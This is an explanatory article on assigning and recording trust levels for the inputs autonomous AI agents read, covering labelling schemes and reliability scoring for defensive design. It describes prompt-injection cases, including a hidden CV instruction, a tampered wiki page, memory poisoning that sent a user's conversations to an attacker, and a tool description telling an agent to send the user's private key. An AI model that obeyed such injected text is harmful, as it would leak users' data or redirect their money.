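# Assigning and recording trust levels for information sources used by autonomous systems

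## What a trust level on an input says

An autonomous system acts on information it did not produce. A purchasing program reads invoices and emails, and a connected car receives hazard messages from other cars. Somebody has to decide how far the system may rely on each of these inputs. A trust level records that decision as a value a program can use. The value is attached to an input or to its source, and it limits what the system may do with the input. The source is the person, system, document or sensor the input came from. The value may be a category, such as trusted or untrusted, or a number, such as an estimate of how often the source is right.

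Much of the recent work on trust levels concerns agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses actions, such as calls to software tools, and receives their results. Agents make an old problem harder because the model that chooses the actions also reads the inputs, and it reads them all as one text.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user,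 and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A web page fetched early on therefore stays in the prompt for later queries, unless the program condenses the conversation to save space.

The prompt contains some information about where its parts came from. Each item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. However, the model does not reliably act on this information.

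When a database runs a parameterised query, which is a command with fixed slots for values, it never executes a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation between commands and values, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it for interview, the model may follow that instruction as though the recruiter had written it.

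This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in an input so that a language model treats it as an instruction. The candidate's version is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the system and only leaves text where the system will read it. The damage depends on the tools the model can call, and David C advises assuming that the worst case equals giving the attacker direct access to all of them.

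In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags, the markers that separate a user's words from a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. Then they trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from the tag's effect on the activations.

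Ye and colleagues ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. With correct tags, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. So the text's style determined how the model represented it, and the tags made almost no difference. They found the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack's success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest.

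Models also lose track of sources when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models a request to edit some pasted text, with a stray remark by the user on the line below it. In one case, a model reworded the remark "I barely slept last night" and included it in the edited text. Models made this kind of mistake in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 19% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 32%. Markers around the pasted text cut those two rates to 2.0% and 11.7%. The remarks contained no requests, so the test does not measure obedience to hostile commands, but it suggests that the underlying weakness also appears in ordinary use.

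Could training remove it? OpenAI reports that models trained to rank instructions by trust level became more robust to injected text in tool results. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training cannot remove it completely. Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representation of it. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

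$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible method of guessing which set a representation came from is wrong 5% of the time.

The formula is standard, but the result depends on the claim that the two sets overlap. They clearly do for single tokens, since the word "the" starts with the same representation in a command and in a CV. For the later representations, which reflect the surrounding text and drive the model's behaviour, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. An error rate above zero could also be very small. Their result is probably best read as a reason not to expect a guarantee from the model, and it gives little indication of how often a good model will fail.

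The limit also does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead, an exception that matters a great deal in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, reaches a similar design from the practical side. It treats the model as an untrusted component and enforces the rules outside it with a policy check, which is ordinary program code that allows an action, refuses it or refers it to a person before it runs. Because this check cannot determine intentions, it needs a trust level with a definite meaning.

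### Four questions behind one word

People call an input "trusted" for at least four different reasons.

An input is authentic if it came from the source it names. Integrity concerns who could have written or altered the input. An integrity label records this as a category, such as trusted or untrusted, and a program can often assign it without examining what the text claims. Reliability is how often the source's statements turn out to be correct. Measuring it requires a track record, and a reliability score expresses it as a number.

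Authority is a source's right to determine a given decision, whether or not its statements are true. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, followed by system messages, developers, users and then guidelines that context can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages. A model may use such text as information but should ignore any instructions in it unless someone with authority has delegated authority to it. Anthropic likewise names the "principals" whom its model Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build on its interface, and end users. Neither company includes the sender of an email the agent reads among those with authority.

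One of OpenAI's examples shows that authenticity, integrity, reliability and authority can differ for the same input. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a page of the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now mixes ordinary policy updates with directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. The page is authentic because it came from the address the user named, but its integrity has failed. If someone had kept a record of its earlier instructions, it might look highly reliable, since all of them may have been sound. The page also has authority, because the user delegated authority to it.

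Neither a check on the address alone nor a check on the delegation would have stopped the instructions. OpenAI wants the model to detect that the instructions contradict normal security practice and to ask the user before changing anything. That is sensible, but it works only if the malicious lines are obvious, and a fraudulent bank account number looks like any other.

Integrity labels limit what a piece of data may influence, and confidentiality labels limit who may see it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a design that uses both to keep untrusted data from influencing consequential actions (those whose effects matter outside the system) and private data from reaching people without the right to read it.

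### An 18,000 euro invoice

Ye and colleagues observe that a manager's request to transfer funds is routine, while the same request from a stranger could be catastrophic. In an invented example, a company's purchasing agent must handle an invoice for 18,000 euros. Five inputs are relevant to the payment.

The finance manager has asked the agent, through the company's internal system, to pay the invoice once the goods have arrived. The company's supplier register holds the bank account the supplier has used so far. An email, apparently from the supplier, announces a new bank account. A carrier's automated delivery feed reports that the goods have arrived, and 47 of the carrier's last 50 notices were correct. The agent also has a note in its memory that the supplier is changing banks and will send new details. It wrote the note some weeks ago, after reading an earlier email from the same address.

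| Input | Did it come from the named source? | Who could have written or altered it? | How often is the source right? | What may it determine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager's request | Yes, through the manager's login | The manager | No count | Whether to pay the invoice |
| Supplier register | Yes, the agent reads the company's database | Purchasing staff with editing rights | No count; entries can go out of date | Which account receives the money |
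| Email about the new account | Unconfirmed | Anyone who can send the company an email | No count | Nothing |
| Delivery feed | Yes, over the carrier's secured connection | The carrier's staff and systems | 47 of 50 notices | Whether the goods have arrived |
| Agent's stored note | Yes, the agent wrote it | Whoever wrote the earlier email | No count | Nothing |

The email may well be true, since suppliers do change banks. But it has no authority over the payment, because the company's rules require payment to the account listed in its register. Someone in purchasing should call the supplier on a number the company already holds and, if the supplier confirms the change, correct the register. Until then, payments go to the listed account, even if it is out of date. The company accepts an occasional late payment so that strangers can't redirect its money.

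Of the five sources, only the carrier has a measured record, which is 94% on a simple count. Suppose the company used one trust scale for everything and let any source above 90% influence payments. It would then accept new bank details for the supplier sent over the carrier's connection, even though the carrier's record covers only parcels. Authority depends on both the source and the decision, so one number per source cannot represent it.

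The stored note is perhaps the easiest to misjudge. The agent wrote it, so it is authentic, and it seems to confirm the email. But its content came from an earlier message from the same address, so one outsider may have made the same claim twice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a similar attack on ChatGPT's Mac application, in which an attacker used text in an outside document or website to plant instructions in the application's stored memories. The application then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

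### The steps in order

The payment to the new account can serve to trace how a trust level does its work.

1. Assign. When the email arrives, the company's software labels it untrusted because anyone could have sent it. The model has no say in this.
2. Carry. The model copies the new account number into a draft payment. The number keeps the email's label, and so would a summary of the email.
3. Apply. Before the payment runs, a policy check finds that the account number is untrusted and refuses the payment or refers it to a person. Microsoft has the same sequence up to this point, under the names label, propagate and check before acting. David C passes on a blunter rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's.
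4. Record. The system stores a trust record, an entry that states which level the email received, by which rule, on what evidence and with what effect on the payment.
5. Audit. Someone later takes the trust record and tests whether the level was justified and whether the system obeyed it. For this email, the auditor could begin by asking the supplier whether it ever changed banks.

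## Assigning a level from where the input came from

The label on the supplier's email depended only on the channel, because anyone can email the purchasing company. A company can work out most integrity labels this way before the agent runs.

Assigning trust levels starts with listing every channel through which text reaches the model. These include emails, web pages and database records, as well as channels that are easier to forget, such as error messages, logs, the agent's own notes and tool descriptions. For each channel, someone has to determine who can write to it. This may be more people than the channel's designers expected, as the attack on ChatGPT's stored memories showed.

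Once the company knows the possible writers, it assigns the label that fits the least trustworthy of them. It also needs a default label for inputs missing from the list, such as results from a tool that a colleague connected last week.

A label should depend only on facts an attacker can't change. An email's display name is useless for this because the sender chooses it. The receiving server's check of the sending domain is better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts labels and the code that handles them as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The model is outside that base, so it shouldn't assign labels. Zhang (2026) follows this principle in *Agent libOS*, a runtime for long-lived agents in which the host program maintains the labels. A model can't make a destination trusted by claiming in a tool call that it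 is trusted. Raising a stored object's trust level requires a specific permission that the agent's ordinary memory tools cannot request.

### Two levels, a chain or a set of writers

The simplest scale has two levels, trusted and untrusted. That is enough for a rule such as "untrusted data may not influence a payment", but it gives someone who has contributed for ten years the same level as someone who opened an account this morning.

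The software hosting site GitHub uses a longer chain of trust levels for agents that handle a project's issues (reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to its files). In GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an item's level depends on its author and on whether a maintainer has endorsed it.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests that a maintainer has accepted into the project; changes already in its main version |
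| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Items from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Items from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items from users the project has blocked |

The levels are in a strict order, so a project can set one threshold, and the software removes items below it before assembling the agent's prompt. GitHub sets the default threshold at "approved" for public repositories and "none" for private ones. In GitHub's example of a maintenance agent, the project lowers the threshold to "unapproved" so that the agent can read reports from newcomers. The software removes items from blocked users at every threshold.

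A third kind of scale records the set of people who could have written or altered an input. If $W(x)$ is that set for input $x$, then

$$a \text{ is at least as trusted as } b \iff W(a) \subseteq W(b)$$

Only purchasing staff can edit the supplier register, while anyone can write the email, so the register ranks above the email. The carrier's staff and systems write the delivery feed. Neither that group nor the purchasing staff contains the other, so the register and the feed have no rank relative to each other. A payment rule based on these sets of writers can require that everyone who could have written the account number has authority over bank details, which a threshold on a single ranked scale can't express. The drawback is that someone has to keep the lists of writers up to date.

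Current agent systems more often use sets for readers. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, define a label as a pair $(R, t)$, where $R$ is the set of people who may read the data and $t$ is a trust level on a chain. One label is at least as restrictive as another when it has no additional readers and no higher trust level:

$$(R', t') \leq (R, t) \iff R' \subseteq R \text{ and } t' \leq t$$

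A smaller set of readers means tighter restrictions, whereas a smaller set of writers means more trust.

### Sending the label with the data

The label has to reach the program that will enforce it. Many agents call their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool runs on a server, and the program around the model acts as the client. MCP messages have a metadata field, `_meta`, and a Microsoft prototype from June 2026 uses it to label both tool calls and tool results. Clients that don't support labels can work as before.

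Each label uses JSONPath notation to identify the part of the message it covers. The symbol `$` means the whole message, and a longer path picks out one value inside it. A part without its own label takes the label of the part that encloses it. An unlabelled container takes its label from what it contains.

Suppose a lookup in the supplier register returns an account number and a remarks field, into which purchasing staff sometimes paste passages from suppliers' emails. In Microsoft's format, slightly simplified, the result could look like this:

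```json
{
  "structuredContent": {
    "account": "the account number on file",
    "remarks": "text pasted from a supplier's email"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "private" },
      "$.structuredContent.account": { "integrity": "trusted" }
    }
  }
}
```

The whole result is untrusted except for the account number. If someone later adds a field to the register and forgets to label it, that field will be untrusted too.

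GitHub's MCP server, which GitHub and Microsoft extended together, attaches only one label to each result. According to the labelling package's documentation on pkg.go.dev, this is because all the items in a result enter the model's context together, and the model can then copy them anywhere together. Separate labels would help only if the client could keep some items apart. Microsoft describes one way to do this, in which the client replaces untrusted values with placeholders and shows the model the rest.

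All of this is still experimental. GitHub's server sends labels only when configured to, and GitHub's command-line agent supports them for only some tools. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on adding labels to the protocol.

### GitHub's rule for public and private repositories

Microsoft summarises GitHub's labelling rule as treating files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. The rule takes almost no work to apply, because the server already records whether a repository is public. It also has a sound basis, since outsiders can get text into a public repository through a pull request, while only collaborators can change the files in a private one.

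GitHub's own documentation describes a more careful rule.

| Content | Public repository | Private repository | GitHub's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and committed changes | Untrusted | Trusted | Only in private repositories do collaborators control all changes |
| Issues | Untrusted | Untrusted | An attacker can control the text |
| Logs of automated jobs | Untrusted | Untrusted | Logs repeat text from downloads and proposed changes |
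| Security alerts | Untrusted | Untrusted | Alerts quote code and outside advisories |
| Releases, branches and tags | Trusted | Trusted | Creating them requires push access, the right to change the repository directly |

The package treats issues as untrusted even in private repositories, contrary to Microsoft's summary. An earlier version, published on 18 May and documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), already had this rule, so Microsoft's sentence is probably a simplification. The stricter rule is right because a support employee may paste a customer's complaint into a private issue, and the customer could have written anything.

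The same thing can happen with files. If a developer copies an outside library and its documentation into a private repository, the text is labeled trusted because a collaborator added it, even though a stranger wrote it. The problem also arises when a coding agent saves a summary of a web page as a project file. If a security alert quotes a line from such a file, the line is untrusted in the alert but trusted in the file. The file rule is based on who could put the text there, which isn't always the person who wrote it. A company could reduce the error by listing folders of copied material as a separate channel with a lower label.

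The rule can also be too strict. Many public projects have maintainers who review every change, but the rule still marks all their files as untrusted. GitHub's MCP server gives these changes the lowest integrity label, while GitHub's workflow filter puts them at "merged", its highest level. They differ because only the filter treats a maintainer's acceptance as endorsement. Both positions are defensible, since a maintainer who accepts a change has probably checked that the code works but may not have looked for sentences aimed at a language model.

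GitHub (2025) also offers a "lockdown mode" that, in public repositories, shows the agent only content written by collaborators with push access. This keeps out an issue opened by a stranger, but the stranger's text can still reach the agent if a collaborator quotes it in a comment.

### Who should assign the label

Users know who they are dealing with and what they want done, but they seldom know how a piece of text got into a database field. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers and 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Eight of the papers dealt with trust labelling, but none of the 21 systems offered it to users, while 15 asked users to approve individual actions. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of adoption more to the concept than to the effort involved, because labels on data don't match how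 people normally think about their information.

The developer who builds the agent knows which tools it uses and can find out who has write access to each. Assigning levels takes more work as the number of tools grows. For example, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to the output of existing MCP servers, but for each tool someone must specify the structure of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. All three may need revision whenever the tool changes.

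Tool providers know most about the origin of their data. A mail service knows whether it verified a sender, and a shop knows which paragraphs its customers wrote. Providers also need to label their data only once for all their clients. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that MCP should require labels from every server. These would cover what the tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A provider could also mark some labels "unsure", and the client could then ask the user.

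However, a provider can be careless or dishonest. Doshi and colleagues would probably accept a company's labels for its own tools. For tools from an open market, they suggest buying only from trusted vendors or requiring certification. They tested the proposal in a formal model of an agent but had not yet built the program that would enforce it.

An automatic rule is consistent and easy to apply, but it can use only the metadata it receives. Microsoft suggests labelling everything from an "open-world" tool, one that reaches outside systems, as untrusted. This is safe but crude, because an emailed request from the finance manager would get the same label as spam.

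The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which automatic rules set the defaults and developers label the few channels that payments or deletions depend on. Providers' labels can add detail where the company has its own reasons to trust the provider. Users should have to decide only occasional exceptions.

### Verified senders and self-described tools

Authenticating an input isn't enough to justify labeling it trusted. A valid login, for example, shows only which account sent a message. Someone may have stolen the account, or its owner may be passing on another person's words.

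GitHub's treatment of Dependabot, a program that monitors a project's outside software for known vulnerabilities, illustrates the second problem. The workflow filter places items from recognised bots such as Dependabot at "approved", but the MCP server labels Dependabot's alerts untrusted because they contain advisory text from outside. GitHub knows which program produced the alert, but that doesn't make the quoted text safe. The company has the same problem if the finance manager pastes part of a supplier's email into a payment request. The system can treat the manager's instruction as trusted and the pasted passage as untrusted, provided it stores them in separate fields.

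Tool descriptions need a separate check because they enter the prompt before the agent has called any tool, and the model relies on them to decide which tool to use. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a file-upload tool whose description contains an instruction to read the user's private key and send it as a note. Other descriptions exaggerate but contain no command, so a filter that searches for malicious instructions will miss them. For example, the description of one real tool for retrieving programming documentation advertised "highest quality" results, and a model could choose that tool even when the user had asked for a competitor.

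Ye, Zhang and colleagues ignore a tool's supplied description and generate a new one from its code. They extract the relevant code, remove the comments, shorten long names and have a language model describe the rest. Then they run the tool to test the description's claims. Across 52 tools, the new descriptions improved task success by 4.3% on average and cost about 1.3 cents each to generate. But when attackers put misleading names in the code itself, their success rate ranged from 44.7% to 67.4% over 15 rounds. The researchers call the method resilient because the rate didn't rise steadily, but at those rates a generated description needs further review before anyone labels it trusted. The method also requires the source code, which a company may not have for a remote service.

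False descriptions can also undermine labels. MCP lets a provider declare that its tool only reads data and does not contact outside systems. Microsoft suggests that clients could allow such tools unconditionally. A dishonest provider could then avoid the policy check by making both declarations falsely, so the company using the tool should verify them before any rule depends on them.

### Systems with only some labels

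Few companies will label every tool before they start using an agent. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted may prevent the agent from finishing ordinary work, while treating it as trusted lets an attacker use any channel the company forgot to label.

Kravchenko and colleagues avoid both defaults in APPA, a system that checks an agent's tool calls. They label the result of an unlabelled tool "unknown", a status with no position on the trust scale because the true level could be either trusted or suspicious. APPA stores the combined label of everything it can classify and a list of the sources it can't. The agent keeps working until it proposes an action whose policy needs one of the missing levels.

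At that point APPA runs a "cast", a procedure that the company has registered in advance for classifying the source. A cast might look up an account in a staff directory or run a classifier on the text. Since an attacker may fool a classifier, each cast has a ceiling, the highest label it may return. If the known label is $L_{\text{est}}$ and the cast returns $\lambda$, then

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{est}} \wedge \lambda, \qquad \lambda \leq \text{ceiling}$$

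The symbol $\wedge$ takes the lower of the two trust levels and keeps only the readers that both labels allow. A cast can therefore lower the existing label or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If APPA has no suitable cast, or the cast fails, the action doesn't go ahead.

If the purchasing company adds an unlabelled exchange-rate tool, the agent can immediately use it to draft a cost summary. But a payment whose amount depends on the exchange rate has to wait until APPA can establish the tool's level.

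Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this method never allows an action that complete labels would have blocked. Their proof assumes that no cast returns a higher label than the source deserves, so a company still has to get its casts right. In 1,320 test runs with APPA's protections on, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model, the prompts and the benchmark. The runs repeated 44 task designs and tested APPA as a whole, including its methods for recovering from a blocked action, so they provide little evidence about gradual labelling on its own.

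### Labelling parts of a web page

A single web address can serve the operator's own text, customers' reviews and a user's private messages on one page. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the site's operator knows which is which. In its design, which is for agents that use a web browser, operators label parts of their pages as trusted or untrusted and specify who may read them. An unlabeled part takes the label of the nearest labeled part that encloses it.

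On a shop's page, for example, the product name and price are trusted. A customer review containing an instruction to email a stranger is untrusted, so SPIDES shows the agent a placeholder instead. The agent can ask to see the text, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the agent needs the user's approval for later consequential actions.

Users list the sites whose operators they trust. SPIDES ignores the labels on all other sites and treats all their content as untrusted and public. On a listed site, anything without a label is trusted and public, so the operator has to mark only the exceptions. But if a shop adds a question-and-answer section and forgets to mark it, SPIDES trusts what customers write there. The register result shown earlier has the opposite default, so a forgotten field only causes delay.

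Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 interlinked websites they had built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that once a model had read untrusted text, an attacker could dictate its output. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models, and the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, a defence that checks only whether data is moving between sites. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, from a simulated user who never approved anything unsafe.

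The researchers labelled the sites themselves, so the result shows what correct labels can achieve. Operators will make mistakes, and measuring the effect of those mistakes requires separate tests with deliberately wrong labels. If an operator marks a review as trusted, the reviewer can influence a purchase. If the operator marks the price as untrusted, the agent has to ask for approval of purchases it could have made alone.

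Leaving a site off the list of trusted sites can weaken protection. If a user forgets to list their bank, SPIDES treats the account data as public. It also assumes the user has no account there, so it applies its weaker rule to clicks on the bank's pages. If the user lists a hostile site, the site's operator can mark malicious text as trusted. A company should therefore work out what each error would cause before choosing a default.

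### Labels for the purchasing agent

The table below applies the procedure to the purchasing example and adds two channels, the register's remarks and the tool descriptions. A two-level scale rates both the register's account number and the delivery feed as "trusted", so the payment policy must also use the list of possible writers to keep the carrier from supplying a bank account.

| Input | Possible writers | Label | Basis for the label | Effect of the opposite label |
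|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager's request | The manager | Trusted | Login to the internal system | Someone must confirm every request again |
| Register: account number | Purchasing staff with editing rights | Trusted | The database's access list | Every payment waits for a person |
| Register: remarks | Purchasing staff and anyone whose text they paste | Untrusted | Default for register results | A supplier's pasted text could change a payment |
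| Email about the new account | Anyone | Untrusted | Automatic rule for incoming email | A stranger could redirect the money |
| Delivery feed | The carrier's staff and systems | Trusted, for deliveries only | Secured connection and the developer's review | Someone must confirm each delivery by hand |
| Agent's stored note | Whoever wrote the earlier email | Untrusted | The earlier email's label | The same stranger could redirect the money later |
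| Tool descriptions | The tools' providers | Untrusted until the developer has reviewed them | The developer's review of each version | A provider could steer the agent's choice of tools |
| Anything not listed | Unknown | Untrusted | The company's default | A forgotten channel could influence payments |

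## Scoring a source on its track record

The label on the carrier's feed restricts it to deliveries but doesn't include an estimate of how often its delivery notices will be wrong, as three of the last 50 were. Estimating that requires a reliability score. Intelligence services were grading their sources long before autonomous agents existed.

### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's intelligence division developed the best-known scheme during the Second World War, and NATO members still use it. An analyst gives each report a letter that rates its source and a number that rates its content.

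| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's history, and the number depends on whether the content is logical, fits other information and has independent confirmation. A report graded A5 is an improbable claim from an excellent source. F means that the source has no history to judge, whereas E, the lowest grade, means a history of invalid information. A single number between 0 and 1 can easily make these two cases look the same.

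Under the rules, analysts choose the letter and the number separately, so that a source's good reputation doesn't make an unlikely claim look credible. In practice, they don't seem to keep the two separate. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1968 study in which raters mostly chose matching grades such as A1, B2 or C3, and 1978 work suggesting that raters used the letter as a guide to the number. Matching grades don't prove a mistake, since reliable sources do send more true reports. But a reader will probably treat "A1" as two separate reasons to believe the report, when the analyst may have had only one.

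Readers aren't consistent either. In a 1975 study that Kelly and colleagues describe, US Army captains first compared pairs of graded reports and later gave a probability for each grade. In a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the earlier comparison or did not distinguish between the two reports.

Kelly and colleagues ran two experiments on how people interpret the grades, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six pairs of grades with no report attached: A1, A5, E1, E5 and two less extreme pairs, such as A3 and C1. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each pair of grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They gave every rating except trustworthiness twice so that the researchers could measure how consistent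 each person's ratings were.

Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, by similar amounts overall. Analysts rated E1 information, which comes from an unreliable source but has been confirmed by others, as slightly more accurate than A5 information, while non-experts saw no clear difference. Both groups rated A5 as more trustworthy. The question was about the information, but the word "trustworthy" apparently made people think about the source. In both experiments, accuracy ratings were the consistent predictor of whether people would use the information.

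Each person's ratings were most consistent for moderately mismatched pairs such as A3. An earlier study, by three of the same researchers and a colleague, had found that ratings were most consistent for matching pairs. Kelly and colleagues reanalysed that study's data with a different measure of error and found an average error of 0.30 for matching pairs and 0.20 for moderately mismatched ones. Because the result reverses when the error measure changes, it is a weak basis for redesigning the scale.

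Would a number be easier to use than a letter? Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 soldiers reports from sources of stated reliability and asked which of two hypotheses was more likely, and by what odds. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.9 if an attack is coming and 0.1 if it isn't, so that the observation itself favours an attack by nine to one. If the source is right 70% of the time, whether or not the observation occurred, its report is much weaker evidence:

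$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.66}{0.34} \approx 1.9$$

Johnson's subjects seemed to judge each report as though it were true and then multiply by the reliability. Here that would give 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. Their odds were generally too cautious, but at the lowest reliability they mostly gave the reports too much weight. A source that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question provides no evidence, but this shortcut would still give odds of 4.5. It is therefore better to have ordinary program code calculate and apply the score.

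### A score from counts

Suppose each of a source's reports has the same unknown probability $p$ of being correct, independently of the others. Before any reports arrive, treat every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This assumption is the uniform prior. After $r$ correct and $s$ wrong reports, the probability density of $p$ is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$, which is a beta distribution. Its mean is the estimate for the next report:

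$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,r+1}(1-p)^s\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,r}(1-p)^s\,dp} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

For the carrier, $r$ is 47 and $s$ is 3, so the score is 48/52, or 0.923, compared with a raw proportion of 0.94. The formula adds one correct and one wrong report to every record, which makes little difference after 50 notices but a lot after one. A source with a single correct report scores 0.667 instead of 1.

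Jøsang and Ismail proposed this score for online markets in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 0.8. This is the mean of the curve, which peaks at 7/8, although they call 0.8 the most likely value. The counts can include fractions, so if a delivery notice is right about the arrival and wrong about the quantity, the company could add 0.5 to each count.

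The uniform prior is convenient, but a company that has dealt with many carriers knows roughly how often they are right and could start a new carrier at that average. *SkillCorpus* (2026), which collects reusable skills for agents, similarly starts each source of skills at the average quality of the whole collection, 0.685, and gives that average the weight of ten observations. The uniform prior amounts to a starting value of 0.5 with the weight of two. The researchers took the weight of ten from a rule of thumb about the smallest credible sample and didn't tune it against results.

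Getting the counts right is harder than applying the formula. Warehouse staff can check whether a parcel is there, but many reports can't be checked so easily. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that uses several document collections to answer questions and scores each collection from users' feedback on the answers. The model sometimes answered without using the documents it had retrieved, so a collection could have been credited for an answer it didn't contribute to. The system therefore updates a collection's reliability score only when the answer draws on its documents, and it keeps a separate score for how often the model uses them.

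In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate with each other repeatedly. After each round, a language model counts the relevant events in the public transcript, and ordinary code turns the counts into a score. Because the model reads text written by the agents it is rating, an agent might be able to raise its own score by planting an instruction in the transcript.

### How much evidence supports the score

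A source with two correct reports out of two scores 3/4, the same as a source with 74 correct out of 98 (75/100). With the uniform prior, there is a one-in-eight chance that the first source's true accuracy is below 50%, while for the second that chance is negligible. A program that stores only the score can't distinguish the two sources.

Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, introduced, keeps this difference visible. It replaces the single probability with an "opinion" made of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

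$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

An opinion also includes a base rate $a$, the probability to assume without evidence. A program that needs a single number can compute $b + a\,u$, which equals the score from counts when the base rate is 0.5.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
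| 2 of 2 correct | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 74 of 98 correct | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 47 of 50 correct | 0.904 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.923 |

The constant 2 is the weight of the two imaginary reports in the uniform prior. *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019) treats it as a fixed amount of uncertain evidence in every opinion. Its share of the total evidence shrinks as real reports accumulate.

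The row with no reports corresponds to the F rating in the Admiralty code. In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2013) compares the probability that a fair coin lands heads with the probability of life on a planet in some solar system. Someone might put both at 0.5, although the planet's figure is mostly a guess while the coin's is known precisely. A payment program has good reason to treat an untested carrier differently from one that has been wrong in half of 200 notices, even though both score 0.5.

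### Second-hand records

Sometimes the only available record of a source is someone else's. Suppose the purchasing company has never used a second carrier, but a partner firm reports that 47 of 50 notices from that carrier were correct. The company has checked ten of the partner's earlier recommendations and found eight sound. Its opinion of the partner's advice is then a belief of 0.667, a disbelief of 0.167 and an uncertainty of 0.167.

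Subjective logic handles this by discounting, which weakens an opinion according to the trust in whoever passed it on. In the version that *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) sets out, if $A$ has the opinion $(b_{AB}, d_{AB}, u_{AB})$ of $B$'s advice, and $B$ has the opinion $(b_x, d_x, u_x)$ of $x$, then $A$'s opinion of $x$ is

$$(\,b_{AB}\,b_x,\;\; b_{AB}\,d_x,\;\; d_{AB} + u_{AB} + b_{AB}\,u_x\,)$$
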